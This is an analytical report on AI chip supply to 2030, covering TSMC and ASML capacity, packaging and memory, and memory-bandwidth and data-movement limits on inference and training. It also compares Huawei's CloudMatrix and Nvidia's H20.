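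Wei described the shortage in stronger terms as the summer went on. In June he called supply "a little bit tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July he said the gap between demand and supply was "so big". He gave no figure either time, and the difference may reflect his choice of words as much as a change in the market.

TSMC said on 15 October that, by its own estimate, demand still exceeded supply and that it was working to narrow the gap. It expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to the Korean press report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). The company said its estimate allowed for customers' finances, data centre construction and electricity supply. It had also sent staff to the US to check on construction and power, and Wei said their findings were encouraging.

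This is stronger evidence than a list of orders, because TSMC has discounted what its customers say. TSMC was still describing demand for its own product, on a day when investors were selling technology shares over doubts about AI spending. But it plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 and would bear much of the loss if its estimate were too high.

The shortage may also be spreading to the companies that supply TSMC. In July, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks in its plans to expand, but by October it described the supply of chip-making equipment as tight.

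## How fast chip production can grow

AI chip output can grow quickly while AI companies take over existing factory capacity, but it grows more slowly once every extra chip needs new production lines and machines. This shift will probably happen between 2027 and 2030. In forecasts that separate the number of chips from their quality, output grows about 65% a year until then and 20% to 30% a year afterwards.

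### How long new capacity takes

Larger chip orders take longer to fill. A buyer who wants tens of thousands of GPUs typically waits about six months, because the chips come from production lines that are already running, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. A much larger order requires adding machines to an existing fab (a chip factory), which takes about two years. The lithography equipment takes 12 to 18 months to arrive, and the fab then has to install it and raise the share of chips that work. Building a new advanced fab takes four to five years, including permits.

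Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that a new fab takes three to five years and explain why money can't shorten that much. A fab has to wait for its machines to be made, and the machine makers have to wait for their own suppliers. The paper's main example is the car industry, which cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed in 2020 and then found no spare capacity when buyers came back. The shortage reduced carmakers' 2021 output by about 11 million vehicles and their revenue by about $210 billion. Cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older and simpler ones, yet chipmakers needed about three years to catch up.

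Packaging lines are quicker to add. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, published in 2024, put TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity at 14,000 to 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 and projected 33,000 to 35,000 by the end of 2024. A packaging plant takes one and a half to two years to build, according to one industry estimate.

TSMC also appears to be building its latest fab in Taiwan in less time than the usual figures. In October 2026 the company announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, with production planned for the first half of 2028, less than two years later, though it had probably prepared for the fab well before the announcement.

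### The supply of lithography machines

ASML sells two kinds of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. Nearly all of today's production depends on the standard kind, low-NA. The newer kind, high-NA, prints finer features, but TSMC doesn't plan to use it until 2030.

An advanced wafer goes through these machines about 20 times, once for each layer that needs EUV. ASML's current model handles 230 wafers an hour. At the 84% uptime that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume, one machine can do all the EUV work for about 85,000 wafers a year.

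ASML shipped 44 low-NA machines in 2025. In July 2026 ASML (2026) said it had capacity for around 65 that year, planned to add 30% for 2027, and was looking into another 30% for 2028. These increases would raise capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October the company no longer thought that would be enough, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). It was already taking orders for 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030.

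A 30% rise in ASML's output doesn't raise chipmakers' capacity by 30%, because they keep their machines for years and each new batch joins a large existing stock. The world had about 150 EUV machines in 2022. If ASML added about 50 a year from 2023 to 2025, the total at the end of 2025 was about 300, and the stock would then grow as follows:

| Year | New machines | Total at year-end | Growth in the total |
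|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% |

Capacity could grow somewhat faster than the number of machines, because the machines are getting faster. A model due in early 2027 will handle 260 wafers an hour, 13% more than the current one, and ASML sells upgrades that speed up machines already in use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used 160 an hour for the machines of 2022. Given these differences in speed, capacity might grow by about 30% a year. The gain from faster machines will be smaller if newer chips need more EUV layers.

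ASML can't respond much faster than its customers can. *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that ASML's machines take more than a year from order to delivery, and that the first phase of its second Dutch campus won't be finished until 2029. Ordering a larger factory today would therefore add little to chip output before 2030.

### What TSMC is building

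TSMC's budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026 is its highest ever. Its spending from 2026 to 2028 will be well above that of the previous three years. For 2027, analysts surveyed by Bloomberg forecast $75 billion on average, and the bank UBS expects $90 billion.

Reports differ on how many sites this money is paying for. The article by 张 mentions nearly 25 projects under construction, but in the transcript below it, Wei says nearly 20 fabs. The smaller number better fits Wei's breakdown of 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and five or six abroad.

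For AI chips, the 3 nm fabs matter most in the next two years:

| Site | Planned start of 3 nm production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

None of these will be at full output on its first day, so most 3 nm wafers in 2027 will come from fabs that are already running, including the 5 nm lines TSMC is converting. TSMC also expects to more than double its annual 2 nm capacity in 2027, which will increase the supply of phone chips first and AI chips later.

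Wafer capacity has historically grown more slowly than capital spending. Epoch AI found in its 2024 study that TSMC's capital spending grew 15% a year from 2014 to 2023, while its wafer capacity grew 8% a year. Epoch estimated that raising spending by 50% a year would increase capacity by about 27% a year. At the same ratio, the forecasts for 2027, which are 21% to 45% above the 2026 budget, suggest capacity growth of roughly 11% to 24%. This estimate is crude because new processes cost more per wafer and fabs cost more abroad than in Taiwan.

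TSMC is also in talks about using some of the capacity of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory. Wei said they were still discussing the form of any partnership, but that TSMC would have to run the fab. He said TSMC had sent a team to assess sites in Texas. Terafab could bring in money, land and a building, but it would still need EUV machines from ASML, so it would add little to the world's chip output while those machines are scarce.

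### Packaging and memory

Outside estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity vary widely. TecnoAndroid (2026) relays Taiwanese press reports of 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028. Lower estimates are about 90,000 at the end of 2026 and 150,000 in 2028 or 2029.

Capacity was about 66,000 at the end of 2025. On the higher estimates, it doubles in 2026 and then grows 41% a year. On the lower ones, it grows 36% in 2026 and at most 29% a year after that. Both sets of estimates imply that growth will slow, and neither comes from TSMC.

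The analysts cited by TecnoAndroid think Intel's competing technology could also handle the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, where it can already make advanced chips but can't package them, so it flies the wafers to Taiwan.

There is less evidence on memory. ASML expects its sales to memory makers to rise by about 75% in 2026, which suggests a large expansion. But that figure covers tools for all kinds of memory, and much of the output from those tools will come a year or two later. In 2024, Epoch AI cited one forecast that the volume of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would grow 45% a year from 2023 to 2028. It expected output to grow two- to threefold in 2024 alone, largely because manufacturers were switching production lines from ordinary memory to HBM, which is faster than building new lines.

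### Why suppliers expanded late

TSMC had good reason to be cautious about adding production lines before the boom. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, cites some reports that TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines ran at as little as 70% of capacity in 2023. ASML's output hardly grew between 2022 and 2025. It expected to ship 55 EUV machines in 2022 and to record revenue for 40 of them, and in 2025 it shipped 44.

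The costs of too much capacity and too little also fall on different companies. Suppose a wafer sells for $20,000 and TSMC's gross margin is 66%. If TSMC can't make a wafer that a customer wants, it loses about $13,000 in gross profit, leaving packaging aside. If that wafer would have made 20 chips that sell for $30,000 each, Nvidia loses $600,000 in sales and, at its margin of about 75%, about $450,000 in gross profit. TSMC would bear nearly all the cost of an idle fab but receive only a small part of the gain from one in full use, so a fab worth building for the industry as a whole may not be worth the risk to TSMC.

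Buyers can change this by promising to pay in advance. Apple did so for more than a decade, and its commitments to manufacturers rose from $8.7 billion in 2010 to $71 billion in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis' *Apple-TSMC*. Nvidia now does it on a much larger scale, with supply commitments that rose from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware reports that multiyear memory contracts account for most of the latest increase.

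Of the $390 billion, Nvidia expects to pay $69 billion by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the year after that, and $26 billion later. If all of the $203 billion went into products sold that year, it would support sales of about $740 billion at the 72% to 73% gross margin Nvidia expects. That is 60% more than four times Nvidia's sales in the latest quarter. Nvidia has therefore already reserved supplies for most of the growth it forecasts, although its suppliers still have to deliver them. Nvidia may also give suppliers money up front to speed up construction.

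Other buyers are signing long contracts too. *Broadcom sounds the alarm* (Jacobs, 2026) reports agreements of three to four years across the industry, and Samsung is seeking terms of three to five years. A Broadcom manager told reporters that a few years earlier he would have called TSMC's capacity effectively infinite.

Epoch AI argued in its essay on lead times that uncertainty would slow this kind of expansion. Investors would build in steps and pay for each one only after seeing what the last one earned. Every tenfold increase in compute would add about a year to the wait. On those assumptions, a company on course for a trillion-dollar computing system in 2030 wouldn't get it until about 2035. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts years before it can know what the chips will earn count against this argument. But $364 billion of the $390 billion falls due before February 2029, which leaves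 suppliers with few guarantees for a fab that would open in 2030.

### A forecast from 2023

Just before AI chip sales took off, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that Nvidia's data-centre chips used about 20,000 wafers a year, perhaps 0.5% of the world's leading-edge production. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown about 50% a year for five and a half years. If that growth continued until 2042, AI chips would need 25 times as many wafers as the whole world was making at 5 nm at the time of the estimate.

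Revenue has grown much faster than 50% a year. It rose from about $4 billion a quarter when they wrote to $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, a 27-fold increase in about three and a half years. At 50% a year, that increase would have taken eight years.

They also gave a 90% chance that the world could make 200,000 wafers a year for AI within about 15 years, a 50% chance of 2 million and a 10% chance of 20 million. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the four largest US designers used 10% to 12% of about 4 million advanced wafers in 2025, or roughly 400,000 to 500,000. On those figures, AI chips passed the 200,000 level within about two years. If their use of wafers grew 65% a year, it would pass 2 million in 2028 or 2029.

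The paper was more accurate about where the growth could come from. It noted that Nvidia's chip production could grow about a hundredfold if capacity moved over from phones and laptops, because Nvidia used so few of the world's wafers. Fast growth from a 0.5% share didn't require many new fabs, so that growth doesn't refute the paper's warning about how long fabs take to build.

### How long AI can take wafers from other products

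Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm production in 2023. By 2025 the share was about 12%. Even if total output grew 20% a year in between, the rising share accounts for more than three-quarters of the growth in AI's use of wafers. Some of those wafers came from production lines that had been idle, so not all of them were diverted from phone chips.

Judging by TSMC's revenue, phone makers have missed out on new capacity more than they have lost existing capacity. Smartphones fell from 46% of its revenue in 2020 to 29% in 2025, by SemiAnalysis' figures, and to 21% in the third quarter of 2026. But total revenue grew so much that this 21% came to $9.8 billion, about the same as 29% of revenue in the last quarter of 2025. Between those two quarters, revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from about $20 billion to $32 billion. Phone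 makers may still be getting fewer wafers for the same money, since 2 nm wafers cost more.

On 3 nm, this source of growth has almost run out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* forecasts that AI will take 86% of these wafers in 2027, and attributes part of the shift to phone makers' own plans to move to 2 nm. *Apple-TSMC* predicts that Nvidia will overtake Apple in 3 nm wafers by the last quarter of 2027. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless Nvidia overtakes Apple well before then, because an 86% share for AI would leave Apple very few of these wafers all year.

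AI chip production has more room to grow across all advanced wafers from 3 to 5 nm. AI's share of these wafers in 2026 was probably above 25%. If AI's use of wafers grows 65% a year and total output grows 18%, that share rises by a factor of 1.4 each year. It would reach 96% in 2030 if it started at 25%, or in 2029 if it started at 35%.

New processes can extend this period. SemiAnalysis expects Apple to take 48% of TSMC's 2 nm wafers, so when AI companies move their chips to 2 nm, they will be able to bid for capacity that would otherwise go to phones. Each move to a new process gives them a few years of faster growth, as the move to 3 nm did.

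### Projections to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI projected that production of AI chips would grow 30% to 100% a year until 2030, in line with packaging and memory, while production of leading-edge wafers would grow only 5% to 20% a year. AI chip production can grow faster than wafer production as long as AI can take a larger share of the wafers. Epoch assumed that about 20% of them would go to data-centre GPUs. It thought AI could plausibly come to dominate TSMC's most advanced lines, but left this out of its main projection. Within two years, AI had come to dominate TSMC's 3 nm production.

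Dean separates the number of chips from their quality more explicitly. He measures production by the total area of the chips, so that a larger chip doesn't count as a better one. He projects that packaging and HBM capacity would each double every year, but that harder manufacturing would divide that growth by 1.2, so production would grow about 1.65 times a year. Better chips would multiply this by 1.35, for combined growth of about 2.2 times a year. After 2027, a shortage of wafers would cut growth in production to about 1.25 times a year.

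A reader of Nesov's essay used the same two rates for the years to 2028. After that, the reader expected growth of 1.3 times from production and 1.2 times from better hardware, but thought even this might be optimistic and that both could be 1.2.

| Projection | Growth in production | Growth from better chips | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, to 2027 | 1.65× | 1.35× | 2.2× |
| Dean, after 2027 | 1.25× | not given | not given |
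| Reader, after 2028 | 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.56× |
| Reader, cautious case | 1.2× | 1.2× | 1.44× |

Dean's forecast has held up fairly well so far. He expected a world stock equal to 18 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counted more than 15 million in early 2026. Because he began from a higher estimate of the stock, growth has been faster than he expected, at about 3.3 times a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. His clearest mistake was to think wafers were very unlikely to hold back AI chips before 2028. 3 nm wafers were already short in 2026, because most new AI chips needed 3 nm capacity, which he had pooled with 5 nm capacity in his forecast.

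Slower growth in production would take time to show in the total stock. Suppose Dean is right that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s at the end of 2027, including 60 million made that year. If annual production of compute then grew 1.56-fold each year, the stock would still nearly double in 2028 and would reach about 570 million by the end of 2030, ignoring retired chips. If production kept growing 2.25-fold each year, the stock would reach 1.2 billion by then.

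Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that growth in AI compute will slow from about 2.2 times a year to 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because of the limited supply of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It measures compute by the electricity data centres can draw, which would rise from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to 370 by 2031. As a check, it calculates that with about 700 EUV machines in the world by then, and half their capacity devoted to AI, factories could make enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts.

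ASML's newer plans suggest that this ceiling is somewhat low. If the world had about 300 machines at the end of 2025 and ASML kept making 110 a year after 2028, the total would pass 700 during 2030. Production could then grow faster than *Compute Forecast* predicts, if packaging and memory kept up.

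## Whether more chips can do the work of better ones

If a company doubles its number of AI chips, it can run a second copy of its model and serve twice as many users. For that purpose, more chips are as good as better ones. But a second copy doesn't produce a long answer any faster for the user waiting for it. The company can split one copy across more chips to speed it up, but eventually the chips spend most of their time waiting for data from one another.

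### Why generating text depends on memory

Arithmetic usually limits how fast a model processes a user's request, while memory usually limits how fast it generates the answer. According to Ma and Patterson, this is because the chip can process all of a request's tokens at once, as in training, but must generate the answer one token at a time, since each token depends on the previous one.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the time it takes to generate each token. Take a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters for every token, with N parameters stored as 16-bit numbers. Each number takes up 2 bytes, so the chip reads 2N bytes to generate a token. It also does about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. If the chip serves several users at once, it reads the parameters once for all of them but does the arithmetic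 separately for each:

*time per token = max(2N ÷ memory bandwidth, 2N × users ÷ operations per second)*

An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes and do 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Reading and arithmetic take the same time when the chip serves about 295 users (989 ÷ 3.35). With fewer users, the arithmetic units sit idle part of the time. Adding users beyond that point makes everyone wait longer without further lowering the cost per token.

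For a model with 8 billion parameters, the H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the 16 gigabytes needed for each token and about 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one user. A single user therefore gets about 210 tokens a second. If 295 people use the chip at once, each still gets about 210, and the chip produces about 62,000 tokens a second in total. A chip with ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would be no faster for a single user.

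Lower precision doesn't change the figure of 295 users much, because with 8-bit numbers the chip reads half as many bytes and does about twice as many operations per second. Newer hardware hasn't always changed it much either. Nvidia's GB200 does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 and has 2.4 times the memory bandwidth, so it needs about 310 users. Ma and Patterson expect arithmetic speed to keep growing faster than memory bandwidth, as it did from 2012 to 2022. It grew only slightly faster between the H100 and the GB200, but the later GB300 sped up 4-bit arithmetic without adding bandwidth.

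### Why 295 users may not be enough

The formula leaves out the stored context of each conversation. The chip keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in memory so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Each conversation has its own stored results, so the chip has to read them separately for each user.

The stored context can be very large. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a modelling study from Nvidia's research division, estimates that a conversation of 64,000 tokens takes up nearly 16 gigabytes with Llama 3 405B, a dense model from Meta with 405 billion parameters. Thirty-two such conversations and the model together need 881 gigabytes, which exceeds the combined memory of 11 H100s.

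With contexts this long, adding users would never keep the arithmetic units busy. Each new user adds about 16 gigabytes of data to read, but fewer than 100 operations per byte. The chip that Davies and colleagues model, which resembles Nvidia's Blackwell, can do about 560 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. They calculate that 32 users would require about 42 operations per byte, so the arithmetic would take about 7% as long as the reading.

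Mixture-of-experts models also need more users. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Different users need different parts of the model, so a busy system must read nearly all the parameters while doing arithmetic on only about one-eighteenth of them for each user. By Erdil's formula, it would need about 18 times as many users, or roughly 5,400, to keep its arithmetic units busy.

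Model designers can reduce the demand on memory. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed form of the context, which needs far less memory but quadruples some of the arithmetic. Erdil finds that in long conversations, arithmetic can limit models of this kind before memory does.

Software can also leave much of a chip's memory bandwidth unused. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) reports tests of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user at a time. Nvidia's small L4 chip reached 81% of its peak bandwidth, but the H100 reached only 27%. As a result, the H100 read data only about 3.7 times as fast as the L4, although its peak bandwidth is 11 times as high. Better software could speed up the H100 considerably for this kind of work.

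A company can still serve more users by adding more of the same chips, because each chip brings its own memory. If the chips are poorly matched to the work, the company needs more of them for the same total output, which makes each answer more expensive. It is harder to make a single answer arrive sooner.

### Splitting one model over many chips

When several chips share a model, each reads only part of the parameters, so the reading takes less time. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer of the model, and each exchange takes time. Erdil's simplified formula adds the two times together:

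*time per token = layers × 4 exchanges × 2 microseconds × (√chips − 1) + bytes of parameters ÷ (chips × bandwidth)*

The delay grows with the square root of the number of chips because each exchange involves roughly that many of them. For Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, the formula gives approximately these results on H100s:

| Number of H100s | Reading parameters | Exchanging results | Tokens per second for each user |
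|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.4 ms | 0.6 ms | 90 |
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 160 |

The speed peaks at about 26 chips. Going from 8 chips to 26 more than triples the hardware but makes each answer only about 50% faster, and going on to 100 makes it slower. The simple formula is fairly realistic, since the fastest service running this model on Nvidia chips in 2024 generated about 150 tokens a second, within a factor of two of the theoretical maximum.

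Near the top speed, faster communication between chips helps more than faster memory. In Erdil's approximation for large models, doubling memory bandwidth raises the top speed by about 26%, while halving the communication delay raises it by about 59%.

Davies and colleagues assume a much faster network, in which an exchange among 128 chips takes 1.5 microseconds, compared with about 20 in Erdil's formula. Splitting a model therefore keeps making it faster up to a larger number of chips. They estimate that Llama 3 405B generates 86 tokens a second for one user on 8 chips, 290 on 32 and 776 on 128, so sixteen times as many chips make it nine times as fast. On 128 chips, exchanges take up about 44% of the time, so even if reading memory took no time, the model would run only about 2.3 times as fast.

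Davies and colleagues conclude that no system built with HBM3, the generation of high-bandwidth memory in the H100 and Blackwell chips, could give a user 1,000 tokens a second from the largest models they studied when the context is long. Faster memory could raise the speed to between 1,500 and 2,800. This is the strongest evidence that more chips can't always do the work of better ones, because no number of these chips would reach that speed. The result comes from modeling, though, and depends on how the software divides the work.

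A reasoning model that writes 100,000 tokens before it answers takes about seven minutes at 235 tokens a second and less than two at 1,000. More chips let a company produce thousands of these answers at the same time, but beyond a certain point they don't make any single answer arrive sooner. So the limit on speed could make some uses of AI impractical while total AI compute keeps growing.

### How Ma and Patterson would change the hardware

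Ma and Patterson's proposed remedies would let a model run on fewer chips, which would also reduce the delay in communication between them. They concentrate on memory and communication because they consider extra arithmetic "relatively easy to deliver". A stack of their proposed high-bandwidth flash would hold 512 gigabytes and read data at the same rate as the 48-gigabyte HBM stack they compare it with. But it would use up to twice as much power and take much longer to begin each read.

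Ma and Patterson also propose ways to move processors closer to the memory. Putting the arithmetic units at the base of an HBM stack would shorten the distance data travels, so the same bandwidth would need a third to half the power. A custom stack with more connections could also raise bandwidth. But stacked chips are harder to cool, so the arithmetic units might have to run more slowly. Ma and Patterson think this would be acceptable for text generation, which leaves those units idle much of the time anyway.

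For communication, they propose networks in which messages pass through fewer points, and switches that combine the chips' results on the way. They also suggest that a system could sometimes use an earlier result instead of waiting for a late message, if the answers stayed good enough.

Diffusion models, which are common in image generation, could avoid much of the problem. They produce a whole output at once and then refine it. They need more arithmetic but put much less strain on memory, so chips that seem badly matched to today's language models would suit diffusion models better.

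### Data movement as a limit on training

Training seems easier to spread over many chips, because it processes millions of tokens at once. But a training run divides its data into batches and adjusts the model after each one, so it can't finish a batch until it has made the adjustment from the one before. Bigger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size, making them bigger adds little to what the model learns.

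Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use this to calculate the largest possible three-month training run:

1. The model has 100 layers. For each batch, it does two multiplications of large tables of numbers per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, or 400 in all.
2. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including communication, so a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds.
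3. Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion batches. At 4 million tokens each, the run can process about 9×10¹⁵ tokens.
4. By a common rule, a model should train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model would have about 4.4×10¹⁴ parameters.
5. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, which gives a total of about 2×10³¹ operations.

Adding chips can't raise this total, because the limit comes from steps that have to wait for one another.

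Chips become less efficient long before that. In simulations of H100s with ordinary network links between servers, efficiency falls noticeably in training runs larger than about 2×10²⁸ operations. More chips still help, but each adds less. At the typical rates of decline given by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, a developer needs about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips to double training speed.

Nesov estimates that training the largest models of 2024 took about 3×10²⁶ operations. If training compute grew fivefold each year from the end of 2024, it would pass 2×10²⁸ operations in mid-2027 but wouldn't reach 2×10³¹ until late 2031. So data movement could make training less efficient this decade, but it probably wouldn't stop growth before 2030.

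Money would probably run out first. At September 2024 rental prices, 10³⁰ operations on H100s would cost more than $1 trillion, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. The cost per operation has fallen since then, but not enough to make a run of 2×10³¹ operations affordable.

Better hardware can also raise the limit. The simulated H100s have fast links only within groups of eight. If those links joined all the chips, training could grow to about 4×10²⁹ operations before efficiency fell. If the delay were also cut to a tenth, it could grow to 5×10³¹. Nvidia has already made some progress by linking 72 chips in one rack.

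The results depend heavily on how large a batch can usefully be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cautiously assumed that useful batch sizes grow slowly as models get bigger. When they used a more favourable trend from DeepSeek's research, efficiency fell at 3×10³³ operations instead of 2×10²⁸. They consider the higher figure rather optimistic, but a range this wide makes data movement a weak basis for predicting when training will stop growing.

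### Huawei's use of more, weaker chips

China offers a practical test of whether more chips can replace better ones. American export controls keep Huawei from using TSMC, so it makes its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain and links large numbers of them into one system.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 384 Ascend 910 chips. It fills 16 racks, four of which hold only network switches. Chips in different servers exchange data almost as fast as chips in the same server, with less than 3% lower bandwidth and under one microsecond of extra delay.

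Huawei's results imply that each chip can do about 1,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, roughly three-quarters of an H100's peak. The whole system therefore has a peak performance equal to about 290 H100s, compared with about 180 for a rack of 72 GB200s. Huawei links more than five times as many chips to get about 1.6 times the performance.

In Huawei's tests, the system also generated 1,943 tokens of text a second per chip when running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same design as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek gets an average of 1,850 per chip from the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with the same arithmetic speed but slower links. Huawei's chip produced slightly more text with about a quarter less peak arithmetic speed, as one would expect if memory and communication matter more than arithmetic.

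The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Huawei measured its own product in a test with contexts of about 4,000 tokens, while DeepSeek's figure is an average from its service. Huawei may also have tuned its software for the test.

Zuo and colleagues also measured how much output a chip loses when users get faster answers. The 1,943 tokens a second came with a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, so each user received at least 20 tokens a second. When they tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens a second for each user, output fell to 538 tokens a second per chip. At these speeds, a company can still make up the lost output with more chips, but it would need 3.6 times as many.

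Huawei's approach works technically, but it uses a lot of hardware. Matching the peak performance of one GB200 takes about 3.3 Ascend chips. Each Ascend has eight stacks of memory, the same number that Ma and Patterson list for a Blackwell chip, so 3.3 Ascends need about 26 stacks instead of 8. The stacks may differ in size, but a country short of high-bandwidth memory would still struggle to build many of these systems. Huawei's main results measure output per chip and per operation, so they don't show how much more electricity the larger system needs.

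Production is the larger obstacle, because linking more chips can make up for weak ones only if a company can get enough of them. The United States and its allies restrict China's access to advanced lithography machines, logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, all of which China has difficulty making itself. Huawei accounted for only about 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

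### Why Chinese companies bought the H20

To comply with American export rules, Nvidia made the H20 much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but kept its memory fast. By Epoch AI's estimates, buyers spent about $18.5 billion on the chip from the start of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, although it offered only about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar. At its height in early 2025, it accounted for about a tenth of the world's spending on AI chips.

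That one-third figure understates how useful the H20 is for generating text, because peak performance ignores memory. By Erdil's formula, a chip with the H100's memory bandwidth but only a sixth of its arithmetic speed could serve up to about 49 users at once as fast as an H100 could. With more users, the H100 would be faster. Long contexts put more strain on memory, so the weaker chip would stay competitive at higher numbers of users. It would be far slower for training or for processing long requests.

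Chinese companies had good reason to buy a chip like the H20, but they also had few legal alternatives. The United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. We therefore can't conclude from the H20's high sales that buyers preferred its balance of memory and arithmetic.

Sales after the rules changed are more informative. After the United States extended its controls to the H20 in April 2025, quarterly spending on the chip fell from $4.4 billion at the start of the year to $0.2 billion in the third quarter, and Nvidia had a large unsold stock. If the H20's memory had made it a good buy for everyone, cloud companies elsewhere should have bought the unsold chips, especially while other AI chips were scarce. Some may have avoided them because newer chips also had fast memory and were much faster at arithmetic.

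Smuggling is further evidence that Chinese buyers wanted more than they could legally buy. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Since the H20 was legal to sell in China for much of that time, the smuggling suggests that many buyers wanted stronger chips, though some may have wanted more chips of any kind.

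## Whether better designs can make up for scarce production

Better designs have produced more computing from the limited supply of wafers and memory, but this gain is much smaller than the increase in each new chip's speed. In a shortage, a design's usefulness depends on how much work it gets from each wafer, package or gigabyte of HBM. Recent chips are faster partly because they contain more silicon and memory, and partly because they use lower-precision numbers, and precision can't fall much further.

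Nvidia's move from the H100 to the B200 raised speed per chip much more than speed per unit of silicon or memory. By Nvidia's figures, the B200 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. But it has two large dies instead of one, 2.6 times as many transistors and 2.4 times as much memory. TSMC makes both chips on versions of the same process. The B200 is therefore only 25% faster per die, about 5% faster per gigabyte of memory and slightly slower per transistor.

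### Where a thousandfold gain came from

In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, broke down a thousandfold increase in the speed of the company's chips from 2012 to the H100. His *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024) extended the comparison to the B200.

| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Less precise numbers | 16× | 32× |
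| Specialised instructions | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5× | 3× |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× |
| Larger chip area | none | 2× |
| All together | 1,000× | 4,800× |

On a logarithmic scale, less precise numbers and specialised instructions account for 77% of the gain up to the H100, and smaller transistors for only 13%.

Lower precision helped so much because the circuit that multiplies two numbers shrinks faster than the number of bits in them. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, an 8-bit multiplication takes about a fifteenth of the energy of a 32-bit one, and its circuit takes up about a twelfth of the area. The same wafer can therefore hold many more of these circuits.

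Specialised instructions reduce a different source of energy use. A chip uses about 30 picojoules to fetch each instruction and its data, however much work the instruction does. If the instruction is a single multiplication and addition, which takes 1.5 picojoules, the overhead is 20 times the useful work. Newer instructions multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, which reduces the overhead to around a fifth of the useful work. Removing the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of the total energy, so further gains from this approach would be small.

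Skipping zeros doubles a chip's speed only if developers have set half of a model's numbers to zero in a fixed pattern. The comparisons below exclude this speedup.

Dally's chart shows a fivefold increase in speed from the H100 to the B200. Four-bit numbers account for a factor of 2, the second die for another 2, and the manufacturing process for 1.2. The second die saves no silicon, and companies can switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers only once.

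### How much further precision can fall

Epoch AI judges that chip designers had captured most of the easy gains from lower precision by 2025. Common number formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go lower. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and a 2-bit number only four.

Dally is more optimistic. In 2024 he expected roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency from better number formats, more skipping of zeros and less movement of data, though he didn't say when. One of his ideas is to space the available values logarithmically. With 4 bits, this cuts the worst rounding error from 33% to 9%. That might let more models work well at 4 bits, though it wouldn't make the numbers any shorter.

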